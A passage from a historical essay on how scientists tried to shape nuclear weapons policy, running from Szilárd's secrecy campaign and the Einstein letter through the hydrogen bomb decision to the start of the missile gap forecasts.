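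Joliot-Curie refused because he disliked secrecy on principle and needed the credit for his discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart thinks the French would have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. An American news service had also wrongly reported that a group in Washington had announced the French result. George Pegram, the head of the physics department at Columbia, then decided to publish, partly because Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois already knew about the work. Szilárd himself had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

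On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted Paul Harteck's letter to the German Army and a similar warning to the British government. A pact would probably have delayed both by months rather than years. According to Ord, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another after hearing about fission, and able German physicists could have done the same.

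Szilárd had more success in 1940. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant graphite could slow the neutrons in a reactor. Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilárd's side and the figure stayed secret. Later that year German physicists measured carbon's absorption themselves, got a value that was much too high, and committed to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

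Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The Germans could have learned from it that the fault lay in their graphite and not in carbon itself. However, Soviet physicists published accurate measurements in a prominent journal, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. With the right figure, Germany might have found purer graphite and built a working reactor, but it would still have lacked the industrial programme needed for a bomb.

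Szilárd also persuaded Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, to withhold a paper explaining how a reactor could make plutonium. Weeks later, two physicists at Berkeley who had not seen the connection with fission published a paper describing the first step of the process. Protests against their paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a system in which journal editors sent him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks, he and his colleagues controlled all American publication on the subject. The government had no part in the system. Szilárd had asked for official help that April, but an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

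Katja Grace investigated this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her conclusions, Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", though this may not have mattered, because Germany was far behind for other reasons. This seems right. He took a sensible precaution against a danger that turned out to be small. But the silence of American physicists also helped to alert the Soviet Union.

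### The letter to Roosevelt

Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt began as a plan to protect uranium in the Belgian Congo. In July 1939 Szilárd and another refugee physicist, Eugene Wigner, drove out to Long Island to ask Einstein to warn the Belgians against selling uranium to Germany. The economist Alexander Sachs then advised Szilárd to go straight to the White House and offered to deliver a letter. Einstein signed the letter on 2 August, but Sachs did not see Roosevelt until October.

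Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, which met on 21 October. The physicists had meant to ask only for official approval, which would help them raise private money. When the subject of money came up anyway, the Army's representative told them that morale, rather than weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied that in that case perhaps someone should cut the Army's budget. The officer promised them the $2,000 they wanted for graphite, and the sum later grew to $6,000.

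The money took months to arrive. Szilárd recalled that nobody in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939 until the spring of 1940. In February 1940 Szilárd, the leading advocate of secrecy, wrote a paper on how to build a graphite reactor. He used the threat of publishing it to get a meeting, and Einstein warned the government that Szilárd would publish if officials were not interested. In mid-1940 Briggs disbanded a technical subcommittee because Szilárd, Fermi and Wigner were foreigners or recent citizens, which might look bad if Congress investigated a failure. An Army intelligence report quoted in The New York Review of Books called Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist" and Szilárd "very pro-German", and advised against employing either on secret work.

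In November 1940 Columbia finally received a contract for $40,000. The large commitment came a year later, after the British MAUD report. Wellerstein told Grace that without the letter a similar committee would probably have appeared elsewhere in the government, perhaps at the Naval Research Laboratory, and that he doubted the date of the bomb would have changed. Ord gives Szilárd more credit, saying that he did the most to get the American government involved. That may well be true, but the involvement he obtained was slight. The letter may even have caused some delay, since it led to the appointment of Briggs, who filed the MAUD report away.

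Wellerstein regards Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, as probably the most important single person in getting the Manhattan Project started, while Ord lists him among those who held the work back. Both descriptions are fair, because Bush resisted appeals from individual scientists until the British evidence reached him through official channels, and then moved fast. When Roosevelt approved the larger effort in October 1941, he limited decisions about weapon policy to himself and a small group that included Bush and Conant. Bush then told the atomic scientists not to discuss how the government should use a bomb.

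### Whether to tell the Soviet Union

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and soon visited Los Alamos. He saw that an arms race with the Soviet Union would follow, and proposed telling Stalin about the bomb before anyone used it. An agreement would require countries to be open about their industry and military preparations, which none would accept without a guarantee of common security. He also thought the offer itself would be informative. In his memorandum to Roosevelt, quoted in *The atomic bomb* (2017), he argued that governments could judge each other's sincerity only after discussing what concessions each would make.

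Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). Roosevelt was encouraging. Churchill was furious, especially at the suggestion that scientists should make the first contacts, and told his science adviser that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". In September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched.

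Ord argues that the Allies had little to lose by approaching Stalin, because Soviet spies already had access to the technology. Roosevelt and Churchill did not know how much the spies had learned, so the risk looked larger to them. An approach in 1944 would probably not have ended the Soviet programme, which had restarted the year before. It might have reduced the distrust caused by an ally's secret weapon, and the Allies would have learned something from Stalin's answer about his intentions, which they were only guessing at.

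Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined Los Alamos with the British team, left on moral grounds. He said that General Groves had told a dinner party in 1944 that the project's purpose was now to "subdue" the Soviet Union (von Hippel, 2024, *Not just Oppenheimer*). Rotblat's departure did not slow the work. The loss of many senior physicists might have slowed it, because they were scarce and the plutonium bomb was hard to design, but his colleagues stayed. His main influence came later, as a founder of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control.

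Theodore Hall did on his own what Bohr had asked governments to do. In October 1944, aged 19 and working at Los Alamos, he offered his services to Soviet intelligence. According to the KGB's notes, he believed that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon, and that without knowledge of it the country might face blackmail at a peace conference. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, was already passing secrets before he came to America. He later said he kept his friendships with colleagues and his spying in separate compartments of his mind.

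Estimates of the time that spies saved the Soviet Union vary:

| Source of the estimate | Time saved |
|---|---|
| Common estimate, as Ord reports it | One to two years |
| David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme | Two to three years: a bomb in 1951 or 1952 instead of 1949 |
| Michael Gordin, a historian of science | Possibly none, though the spies removed much uncertainty |

According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Gordin is doubtful because Soviet scientists went to the trouble of checking everything they received. The essay argues that checking a design is easier than inventing one, and accepts something close to Holloway's figure as plausible. Holloway's estimate is still an informed guess, because nobody can rerun the programme without the spies. Much of the gain may have come from learning about plutonium early. Soviet scientists heard of it from spies in March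 1943, and might otherwise have had to wait until August 1945, when the American government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, its official account of the project.

Fuchs and Hall each probably mattered less than these figures suggest, because both supplied the plutonium design. With only one of them, the Soviets would still have had the design but less reason to believe it, and confidence mattered to scientists who expected to be shot if the first test failed.

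Hall later said he might have helped prevent the United States from using the bomb on China. However, *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that delaying the Soviet bomb by two years might have postponed the Korean War or even prevented it. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but supported one in 1950, partly because he thought his new bomb would deter the Americans.

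### The summer of 1945

In March 1945 Szilárd wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, arguing that the bomb would matter far more after the war than during it. Einstein recommended him to the president in a letter, as CERN Courier recounts, but Roosevelt died in April. Szilárd then got an appointment at the White House through people who had known Harry Truman, the new president, in Kansas City. Truman sent him to see James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State.

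At the meeting, Szilárd warned Byrnes of an arms race and asked for scientists to advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes wrote afterwards that Szilárd's manner and his "desire to participate in policymaking" had made a poor impression. Szilárd remembered Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. If he remembered correctly, Byrnes saw the money already spent as a reason to use the weapon.

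Scientists at the Chicago laboratory where Szilárd worked tried a more formal route. In June a committee under James Franck, a German refugee who had worked on poison gas in the First World War, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race with the Soviet Union inevitable. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations first. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, chaired the committee that considered the report. He asked four senior scientists only whether a demonstration could be as effective as bombing a city in making Japan surrender. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton answered that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war".

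Von Hippel objects that the question left out the Franck Report's main concern, which was what the Soviet Union would learn from a surprise attack. But scientists answered the question, and they were divided. Teller, once Szilárd's ally on secrecy, argued in July that using the bomb might show people how terrible it was and so help keep the peace.

That month Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, polled 150 of its scientists on five options. The most popular, with 69 votes, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Another 23 chose whatever use would be most effective militarily. The poll gave officials no clear guidance, since a "military demonstration" could mean dropping the bomb on a Japanese target.

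On 17 July Szilárd and 69 others petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the full terms, and to consider the danger of an arms race. The petition probably never reached him. Ord says it went through Byrnes, who opposed it, but according to other accounts, Groves's office delayed it. Groves had already considered imprisoning Szilárd, and after the petition he dismissed many of the signers.

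Reading it might not have changed Truman's decision. He had strong reasons to use the bomb, above all the number of deaths he expected from an invasion, and his senior scientists had told him there was no good alternative. Restraint could have spared many lives in Japan, but it would have done little to prevent a Soviet bomb. A successful public demonstration would have proved to Stalin as clearly as Hiroshima did that a bomb was possible.

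### Civilian control and international control

The scientists won their clearest victory after the war. In the autumn of 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which many younger scientists feared would put even university research on nuclear physics under military secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence urged Congress to pass it quickly, but the younger scientists formed groups at the project's laboratories, sent representatives to Washington, and within a month had a volunteer-run office there. Members of Congress and journalists were eager to meet them. By the end of the year the bill was in trouble, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead.

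Without this campaign, the May–Johnson bill might well have passed. The scientists asked Congress to choose between two ways of running an American programme, and no foreign government had to agree. They changed who ran the programme, but the new commission continued to make bombs.

They also wanted international control, and for a time official policy moved in that direction. Bush, who had pressed Stimson during the war to plan for it, told Truman in September 1945 that a secret race could lead to "a very unhappy world". He thought sharing the basic science would not give away the bomb, because the real secrets were in its construction and manufacture. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

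In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced a detailed plan, based on the work of consultants led by Oppenheimer. An international authority would own uranium mines and operate all the dangerous plants. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a country's uranium plant was peaceful, because any such plant not run by the authority would be a violation. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal in June, added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

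Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, which was to ban the bomb and destroy existing ones first, then set up controls. Each plan left the other side exposed. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

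The talks failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, and the American administration had lost hope by mid-1946. The exposure that year of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed secrets to Moscow, may also have made Americans less willing to give up control.

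Some officials also thought they had plenty of time. Most experts expected a Soviet bomb in four or five years, according to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, but Bush and Groves expected it to take much longer. A different plan or a better negotiator would probably not have been enough. The scientists got a radical proposal adopted as American policy, but they had no influence over Stalin.

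### Authority, understanding and influence

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis studied these efforts and concluded that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision ..." Fame, expertise, good arguments and meetings with presidents were not enough. Lerangis's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (Palladium, 2021) contrasts Szilárd with Vannevar Bush. Bush moved to Washington before the war, learned how the government worked, and won support for a new research agency from the military, Congress and Roosevelt's closest aide. When he met Roosevelt in 1940, the president approved the agency in less than ten minutes.

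Bush had bypassed official channels himself, but he then stopped others from doing the same. When Lawrence pressed him about fission in 1941, Bush told him to use the agency's internal procedure or stay outside altogether. Palladium reasonably defends this on the grounds that Bush received a flood of proposals that all claimed to be vital to the war, and he could not run a large organisation if anyone with a famous name could change its priorities.

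The Burja–Lerangis thesis is too strong as a general rule. Bush held high office and the president listened to him, but he still failed to get international control. Mark Oliphant helped to turn the American programme around in 1941 without holding any American post. The young scientists of 1945 helped to defeat a bill that the War Department, Groves and their most famous colleagues supported. Reviewers of the thesis have accepted a weaker version, that people who want to influence an institution need a good understanding of how it makes decisions. One critic adds that a single case cannot support a universal rule, and that scientists had considerable influence on later arms control, partly through ideas that Szilárd was among the first to propose.

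Grace's study for MIRI fits the weaker version well. She found that Szilárd was right about several important things years in advance, including that a chain reaction was possible and that a bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. His secret patent achieved nothing, and the committee that followed Einstein's letter does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. His secrecy campaign among physicists did more. They knew him, he understood their habits, and the campaign offered them a way to keep credit for unpublished discoveries, which they wanted.

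Starting the project was still easier than steering it, partly because several people could start it independently. Szilárd's letter, the British report or a Navy programme might each have led to a bomb even if another had failed. To steer the project, the scientists often needed several people to agree. Bohr needed Roosevelt, Churchill and then Stalin. If each of three attempts to start has a 40 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. If a plan instead needs three people to agree, and each has a 40 per cent chance of agreeing, it succeeds 0.4³, or 6 per cent, of the time. Real chances are not independent, but the difference is large enough that even a substantial correction for this would not remove it.

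The scientists also lost bargaining power as the work went on. In 1939 only physicists could tell a government that a bomb might be possible, and they were offering something a government facing war would want. By 1945 the bomb was nearly ready. Officials respected the scientists' knowledge of physics but saw no reason to defer to them on diplomacy or war, and the scientists disagreed among themselves on those subjects.

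These scientists also had little time for a second attempt. The people who wanted a bomb project could fail in 1939, try again in 1940 and succeed in 1941, but Szilárd's petition was dated 20 days before Hiroshima.

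## The hydrogen bomb: advisers who said no and a rival already at work

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, led a few American officials and physicists to call for a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. Germany had never seriously tried to build an atomic bomb, but Soviet physicists were already studying a hydrogen bomb. The American government's main scientific advisers nevertheless opposed the weapon, and President Truman overruled them three months later.

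### A weapon without a working design

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, in which light nuclei join together as they do in the sun, while an atomic bomb relies on fission. Its basic fuel, deuterium, is a heavy form of hydrogen and fairly cheap. Once a bomb can ignite the fuel, adding more makes a bigger explosion, up to the largest bomb an aircraft or ship can carry.

Only an atomic bomb could supply the heat to ignite the fuel, and nobody knew whether the fuel would then keep burning or fizzle out. Edward Teller had promoted a design called the Super since 1942, but the only convincing test was to build one and set it off. In 1950 calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, Enrico Fermi and others indicated that the Super would fail. According to Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction*, the idea that worked came early in 1951,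 when Ulam and Teller found a different way to use an atomic explosion to ignite the fuel. So in the winter of 1949–50, the government was debating a crash programme for a weapon whose main design would not work.

### The advice of October 1949

Few people outside the laboratories knew of the hydrogen bomb. Correll (2015) writes that neither Truman nor the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had heard of it before October 1949. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to "make an intensive effort to get ahead with the Super". McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described the campaign that followed in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. Teller joined, as did the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the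 congressional committee on atomic energy. By mid-October they were lobbying the Pentagon.

The Commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, a group of nine wartime scientific leaders under Robert Oppenheimer. Eight of them met on 29 and 30 October (the chemist Glenn Seaborg was in Europe), and none would endorse a high-priority programme. They did not object to nuclear weapons in general. The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended studying how to make more uranium and plutonium, adapting atomic bombs for the battlefield, and testing a "booster", which uses a little fusion to make a fission bomb more efficient. It also thought that a determined effort had "a better than even chance" of producing the Super within five years. That forecast was optimistic for a weapon with no working design, although critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties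 to help his moral case.

The committee objected that the bomb would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones and useful mainly for destroying whole cities and the land around them. Six members (Oppenheimer, James Conant, Lee DuBridge, Oliver Buckley, Hartley Rowe and Cyril Smith) signed a statement that the United States should never build it. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide", worried about radioactive fallout, and expected it to turn world opinion against the United States. They thought an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets used such a bomb, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using atomic bombs. They also thought the United States could set limits on war "by example" if it held back.

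Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate statement calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States would very probably detect another power's test even without inspectors. This was a practical form of verification, since American instruments had just detected the Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory.

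The six recommended unilateral restraint but never gave good reasons to expect Stalin to follow the example. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, which summarises a 1962 history by Robert Gilpin, describes their hope that restraint would show that America was sincere about ending the arms race. Teller and Lawrence answered that the race would continue until the two countries settled their political differences. The bomb's advocates had the better argument on this point. But the committee's point about retaliation applied even if the Soviets built the weapon.

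Bundy's main complaint is that nobody developed the Fermi–Rabi proposal into a ban on testing. Neither physicist pressed it, and no official asked them to explain it further. Oppenheimer understood it, but that autumn he warned the diplomat George Kennan that any plan less strict than the American proposal of 1946 would be too controversial to win approval in time. Rabi later regretted that the committee had left the lobbying to the other side.

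### Truman's decision

The commissioners split three to two against the weapon. They told Truman in a November memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949), that they could not settle the question themselves. He appointed a committee of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who opposed the weapon. The committee met only twice. Meanwhile, McMahon sent the president a 5,000-word brief, and the Joint Chiefs sent a paper arguing that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb. By 19 January Truman thought the Joint Chiefs' position made good sense.

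The three men brought Truman their recommendation in a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950. According to Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" All three nodded, and he said there was no choice. He announced that day that work would continue on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort. Four days before the January meeting, Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying. Bundy thinks the confession came too late to affect the January decision, but a 1990 article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) says it definitely influenced the March order.

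Truman's question was sensible, but the answer could not settle the matter because it covered only the chance that the Soviet Union would rush to build a hydrogen bomb. He also needed to know how likely an American rush was to change who built one first, and how much the United States would lose by coming second, which might be very little for a country with a large stock of atomic bombs.

Truman was unlikely to hear much about either. Secrecy was so tight that Kennan, the head of policy planning at the State Department, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. Newspapers were beginning to report the dispute, and Truman wanted to decide before a public debate forced him to act. Bundy judges that he made the right choice on the evidence he had, but that his advisers should have offered him more than the two options of racing ahead and abstaining alone.

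Strauss and his allies probably sped up the decision more than they changed its outcome. They brought the weapon to the attention of Truman, who had never heard of it, and got an answer in four months. But with a Soviet atomic bomb in the news and the Cold War getting worse, the Joint Chiefs and Congress would probably have demanded the weapon anyway once they learned of it. The opponents had a harder task because they needed Truman to accept a risk that most of his advisers thought he could avoid.

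### The Soviet programme

Soviet physicists had considered the idea almost as soon as the war ended. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) quotes a memorandum of September 1945 in which Yakov Frenkel suggested to Igor Kurchatov, the head of the atomic project, that an atomic bomb could set off fusion. A month later the London *Times* reported a remark by the physicist Mark Oliphant that bombs a hundred times as powerful were now possible. The report unnerved the project's leaders, according to Physics Today (1996). Intelligence about the American work was also arriving, and from 1946 Yakov Zeldovich led a small group studying the problem. In June 1948, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the government brought in Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, then 27.

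All this was still research into whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. In *The Race Accelerates*, Goncharov used Soviet archives to date the decision to build one. By mid-1949 officials had proposals for organising the work, but the leadership took no new decision on the hydrogen bomb until Truman's announcement. Four days later a special committee discussed the programme, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered work on two designs. Goncharov helped to design the 1955 Soviet bomb and is clearly proud of it, but the dates come from official resolutions. The chair of a 1996 conference session on the subject wrote in Physics Today that Goncharov's account of the Soviet research was the most detailed so far.

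The timing suggests that Truman's announcement prompted the Soviet order, but the order would probably have come within a year or two anyway. Stalin's scientists had been studying the hydrogen bomb for years and had only just finished the atomic bomb, which had taken priority. From February 1950, both governments were pursuing the hydrogen bomb, each partly because of the other.

Espionage helped the Soviets less with this weapon than with the atomic bomb. It drew their attention to the subject early, and documents from Fuchs prompted the Soviet government to expand the research in 1948. But Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946, nearly five years before anyone there had a workable design, and much of what he passed on concerned the Super. The Soviets worked on their own version of the Super until the beginning of 1954. His documents also included an idea close to part of the eventual American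 solution, but Soviet physicists thought it too complicated and set it aside. The physicist Hans Bethe dismissed as nonsense the popular story that Fuchs had supplied useful hydrogen bomb secrets and that only Teller's determination had kept the United States ahead.

The first Soviet success came from Sakharov's independent idea, the Layer Cake, which combined fission and fusion but could not produce explosions of unlimited size. The table below shows the main tests on both sides, with dates and yields mainly from Goncharov, Wellerstein's *What If Truman Hadn’t Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (2012) and Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Response*. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons.

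| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type of device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First full hydrogen device, weighing over 50 tons and too big to be a practical weapon |
| 16 November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Very large fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Layer Cake ("Joe 4") | 400 kilotons | Partly fusion; small enough for an aircraft |
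| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Full hydrogen bomb, suitable for an aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | Full hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft |

The better Soviet test to compare with Mike is the one in November 1955, which gives the United States a lead of three years. Comparing Mike with the August 1953 test gives a lead of only nine months.

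### If the United States had held back

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, which the government set up to speed Teller's work, later asked how dangerous it would have been to follow the committee's advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York (1975) imagines that the United States improved its fission bombs but did not start a programme for the Super in 1950, and that the Soviets went ahead anyway. In this scenario, the Soviets would still have exploded the Layer Cake in August 1953. American scientists would have seen from the fallout that it involved fusion, and the government would then have begun its own crash programme.

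Had the work taken as long as it did after Truman's decision, the first American test would have come in April 1956. York thinks it might have gone a little faster, because computers had improved and the booster programme would have supplied some experimental results. He gives two possible dates for the Soviet test:

| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
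|---|---|---|---|
| First full American test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First full Soviet test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| Result | American lead of three years | American lead of about one to three years | Between two months ahead and five months behind |

In the most probable case, the Soviet test would have come later than it did, because Soviet scientists would not have learned from Mike that a much better design existed. In the worst case, the Soviets might have tested a few months before the United States. York argues that this would have mattered little, since a country usually needs several years to get from a first test to a large number of weapons. The United States would also have had its 500-kiloton fission bomb and a far larger arsenal. Wellerstein puts the 1955 stockpiles at 3,057 American weapons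 and 200 Soviet ones.

The Soviet archives, which opened after York wrote, support part of his reasoning. A month after Mike, Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, ordered its scientists to "marshal every effort" on the Layer Cake. News of Bravo in March 1954 convinced them that an effective design for a very large bomb existed, and they found its principle within weeks. But some of them had begun looking for such a design in 1952, before Mike, and in January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov had sketched a partly correct scheme. Without the American tests, the Soviet scientists might have needed about another year, less than the two or three years York allowed.

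The American dates are uncertain too. Wellerstein asks whether Teller and Ulam would have had their idea without the pressure of a crash programme, and whether the programme sped up the work at all. If the Americans had needed two more years after 1953, the Soviets would clearly have been first. Wellerstein doubts that even this would have weakened the American deterrent much, and the size of the two arsenals supports him. York's argument is therefore stronger on how exposed the United States would have been than on who would have tested first.

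Bundy accepts York's argument on technical grounds but not on political ones. A president who had refused to build the weapon and then had to announce an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible political damage. Truman could not ignore that risk, although it threatened him and his party more than the country.

York also thinks restraint might have kept both sides from finding the design until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. They were more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been. He gives such a delay much less than an even chance but thinks it was worth a small risk.

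Sakharov was more pessimistic. EncycloSearch quotes his view that the Soviet side would have seen any American decision to renounce the weapon, temporary or permanent, as "a clever feint" or as weakness or stupidity. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* likewise says that Soviet leaders "did not need any persuasion" to build it. Sakharov was a junior physicist in 1950 and did not know what Stalin was thinking, but he knew the programme from the inside. Weapons and Warfare, a history blog, quotes his recollection that he saw himself as "a soldier in this new scientific war" and believed the work was needed to keep a balance in the world.

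His judgment is a serious objection to the majority's hope of leading by example. It does little to weaken York's argument, which already assumes that the Soviets would have carried on. It also does not refute the case for the Fermi–Rabi proposal, because the United States could have detected a broken pledge without trusting Stalin's motives, and would then have been free to test.

### The attempt to postpone the first test

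A ban on testing could prevent the weapon only if it came before the first successful test. By early 1952 Vannevar Bush saw that the Mike test would end that chance. He sat with Oppenheimer on a panel that advised the State Department on disarmament. Its other members were Allen Dulles of the CIA, John Dickey, the president of Dartmouth College, and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment.

The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record Bush's suggestion on 6 May that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. Americans would not need inspectors on Soviet territory to find out whether the Soviets had kept their word. Bush called this an illustration, not a firm proposal. Dulles suggested other ways to test Soviet sincerity, such as letting a neutral United Nations commission inspect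 one arms factory in each country.

John Ferguson, a State Department official, had doubts about Bush's idea because the United States had been insisting that disarmament must begin with disclosure and inspection, and a deal without them would suggest that they were unnecessary. This was a reasonable worry about the American negotiating position, but it did not address Bush's point. Inspectors were essential to count a country's bombs, but a large explosion was much easier to detect from outside.

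Bush privately took his argument as far as Acheson, who would not try to change a plan with so much technical progress and political support behind it. Nobody asked Truman to postpone the test on the grounds Bush gave. Bundy, the source for this account, is not a neutral witness, since he was the panel's secretary and a friend of Oppenheimer. But he concedes that Acheson was almost certainly right that the momentum was irresistible.

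The Korean War made any agreement harder to imagine, and some who wanted talks preferred to hold them later. In September 1952 Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed announcing a successful test together with a new offer to negotiate controls (Murray, 1952, *Memorandum for the National Security Council*). His plan would have let the United States negotiate from strength, but by then the Soviets would have known that the weapon worked and had even more reason to want one.

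Stalin might well have rejected a test ban in 1952, because it would have stopped the Layer Cake before its first test and left the United States with a much larger stock of atomic bombs. The United States would still have lost little by asking. The Soviets were three years from a comparable test, although American officials could not have known that, and a refusal after a few months would have left the American programme nearly intact.

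### What happened to the opponents

By then Oppenheimer no longer opposed the weapon itself. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, he changed his mind after the 1951 design breakthrough, largely because he thought the Soviets would inevitably build one. In 1954 he gave a less strategic reason, testifying that people go ahead with something "technically sweet" and argue about what to do with it afterwards. He added that the committee would hardly have written in the same tone in 1949 if it had known about the new design.

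He said this at a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, had accused him of being "more probably than not" a Soviet agent, and one of the formal charges was that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of the weapon also blamed him for delaying it. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* presented that accusation to the public but acknowledged that he had never publicly opposed the bomb after Truman's order. The main technical obstacle in 1950 was that the design did not work, which Oppenheimer had not caused. Teller told the hearing that he would feel "more secure" if the government stopped consulting Oppenheimer.

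The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Strauss now chaired, agreed. It officially based its decision on his character and associations, but Gordon Gray, the hearing board's chairman, had also written that an adviser on these subjects should have a "genuine conviction" that the country needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". His standard required advisers to hold a particular view of strategy, and Bundy remarks that President Eisenhower himself would have failed it. The commission's decision ended the official career of Oppenheimer, who had been the government's leading adviser on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the Energy Department cancelled the decision and acknowledged that officials had treated him unfairly. Engelsberg Ideas' *Sakharov and Oppenheimer* quotes part of the department's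 statement.

Most of the other opponents accepted Truman's order, and several helped to carry it out. Fermi worked on the calculations of 1950. Bethe led twelve physicists in publicly asking the United States to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first, and he proposed a very large fission bomb as a substitute. Los Alamos built that fission bomb as a backup instead and tested it as King. Bethe later worked on the hydrogen bomb himself. Lilienthal, who was tired and had already wanted to leave, soon left the government. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, believed that the only person to quit the programme in protest was his father, a factory designer, who kept his reason secret.

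If more people had refused to take part, the calculations and engineering might have gone more slowly. The weapon probably would still have been built, because the decisive idea came from Ulam and Teller, who were willing to work on it. The opponents would have had more influence before Truman decided, when they could have offered him a test ban as a third choice.

Sakharov had a similar experience in Moscow. In 1961, as von Hippel recounts, he told Khrushchev in front of the leaders of the nuclear programme that most of the large tests they were planning were unnecessary. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

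## The missile gap and the forecasts of Soviet missiles

By the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs and were developing rockets to carry them from one continent to the other. Between 1957 and 1961 American officials forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of these intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), far more than the United States. People called this perceived Soviet lead the missile gap. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers. Over the next decade American officials forecast too few Soviet missiles.

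### What an intercontinental missile changed

A bomber needed many hours to reach the other side, and its commanders could call it back. An ICBM would arrive in about half an hour, and nobody could recall it or shoot it down. In 1957 the American nuclear force consisted mainly of Strategic Air Command (SAC) bombers kept at a limited number of bases. Missiles that hit all the bases at once could destroy most of the bombers on the ground.

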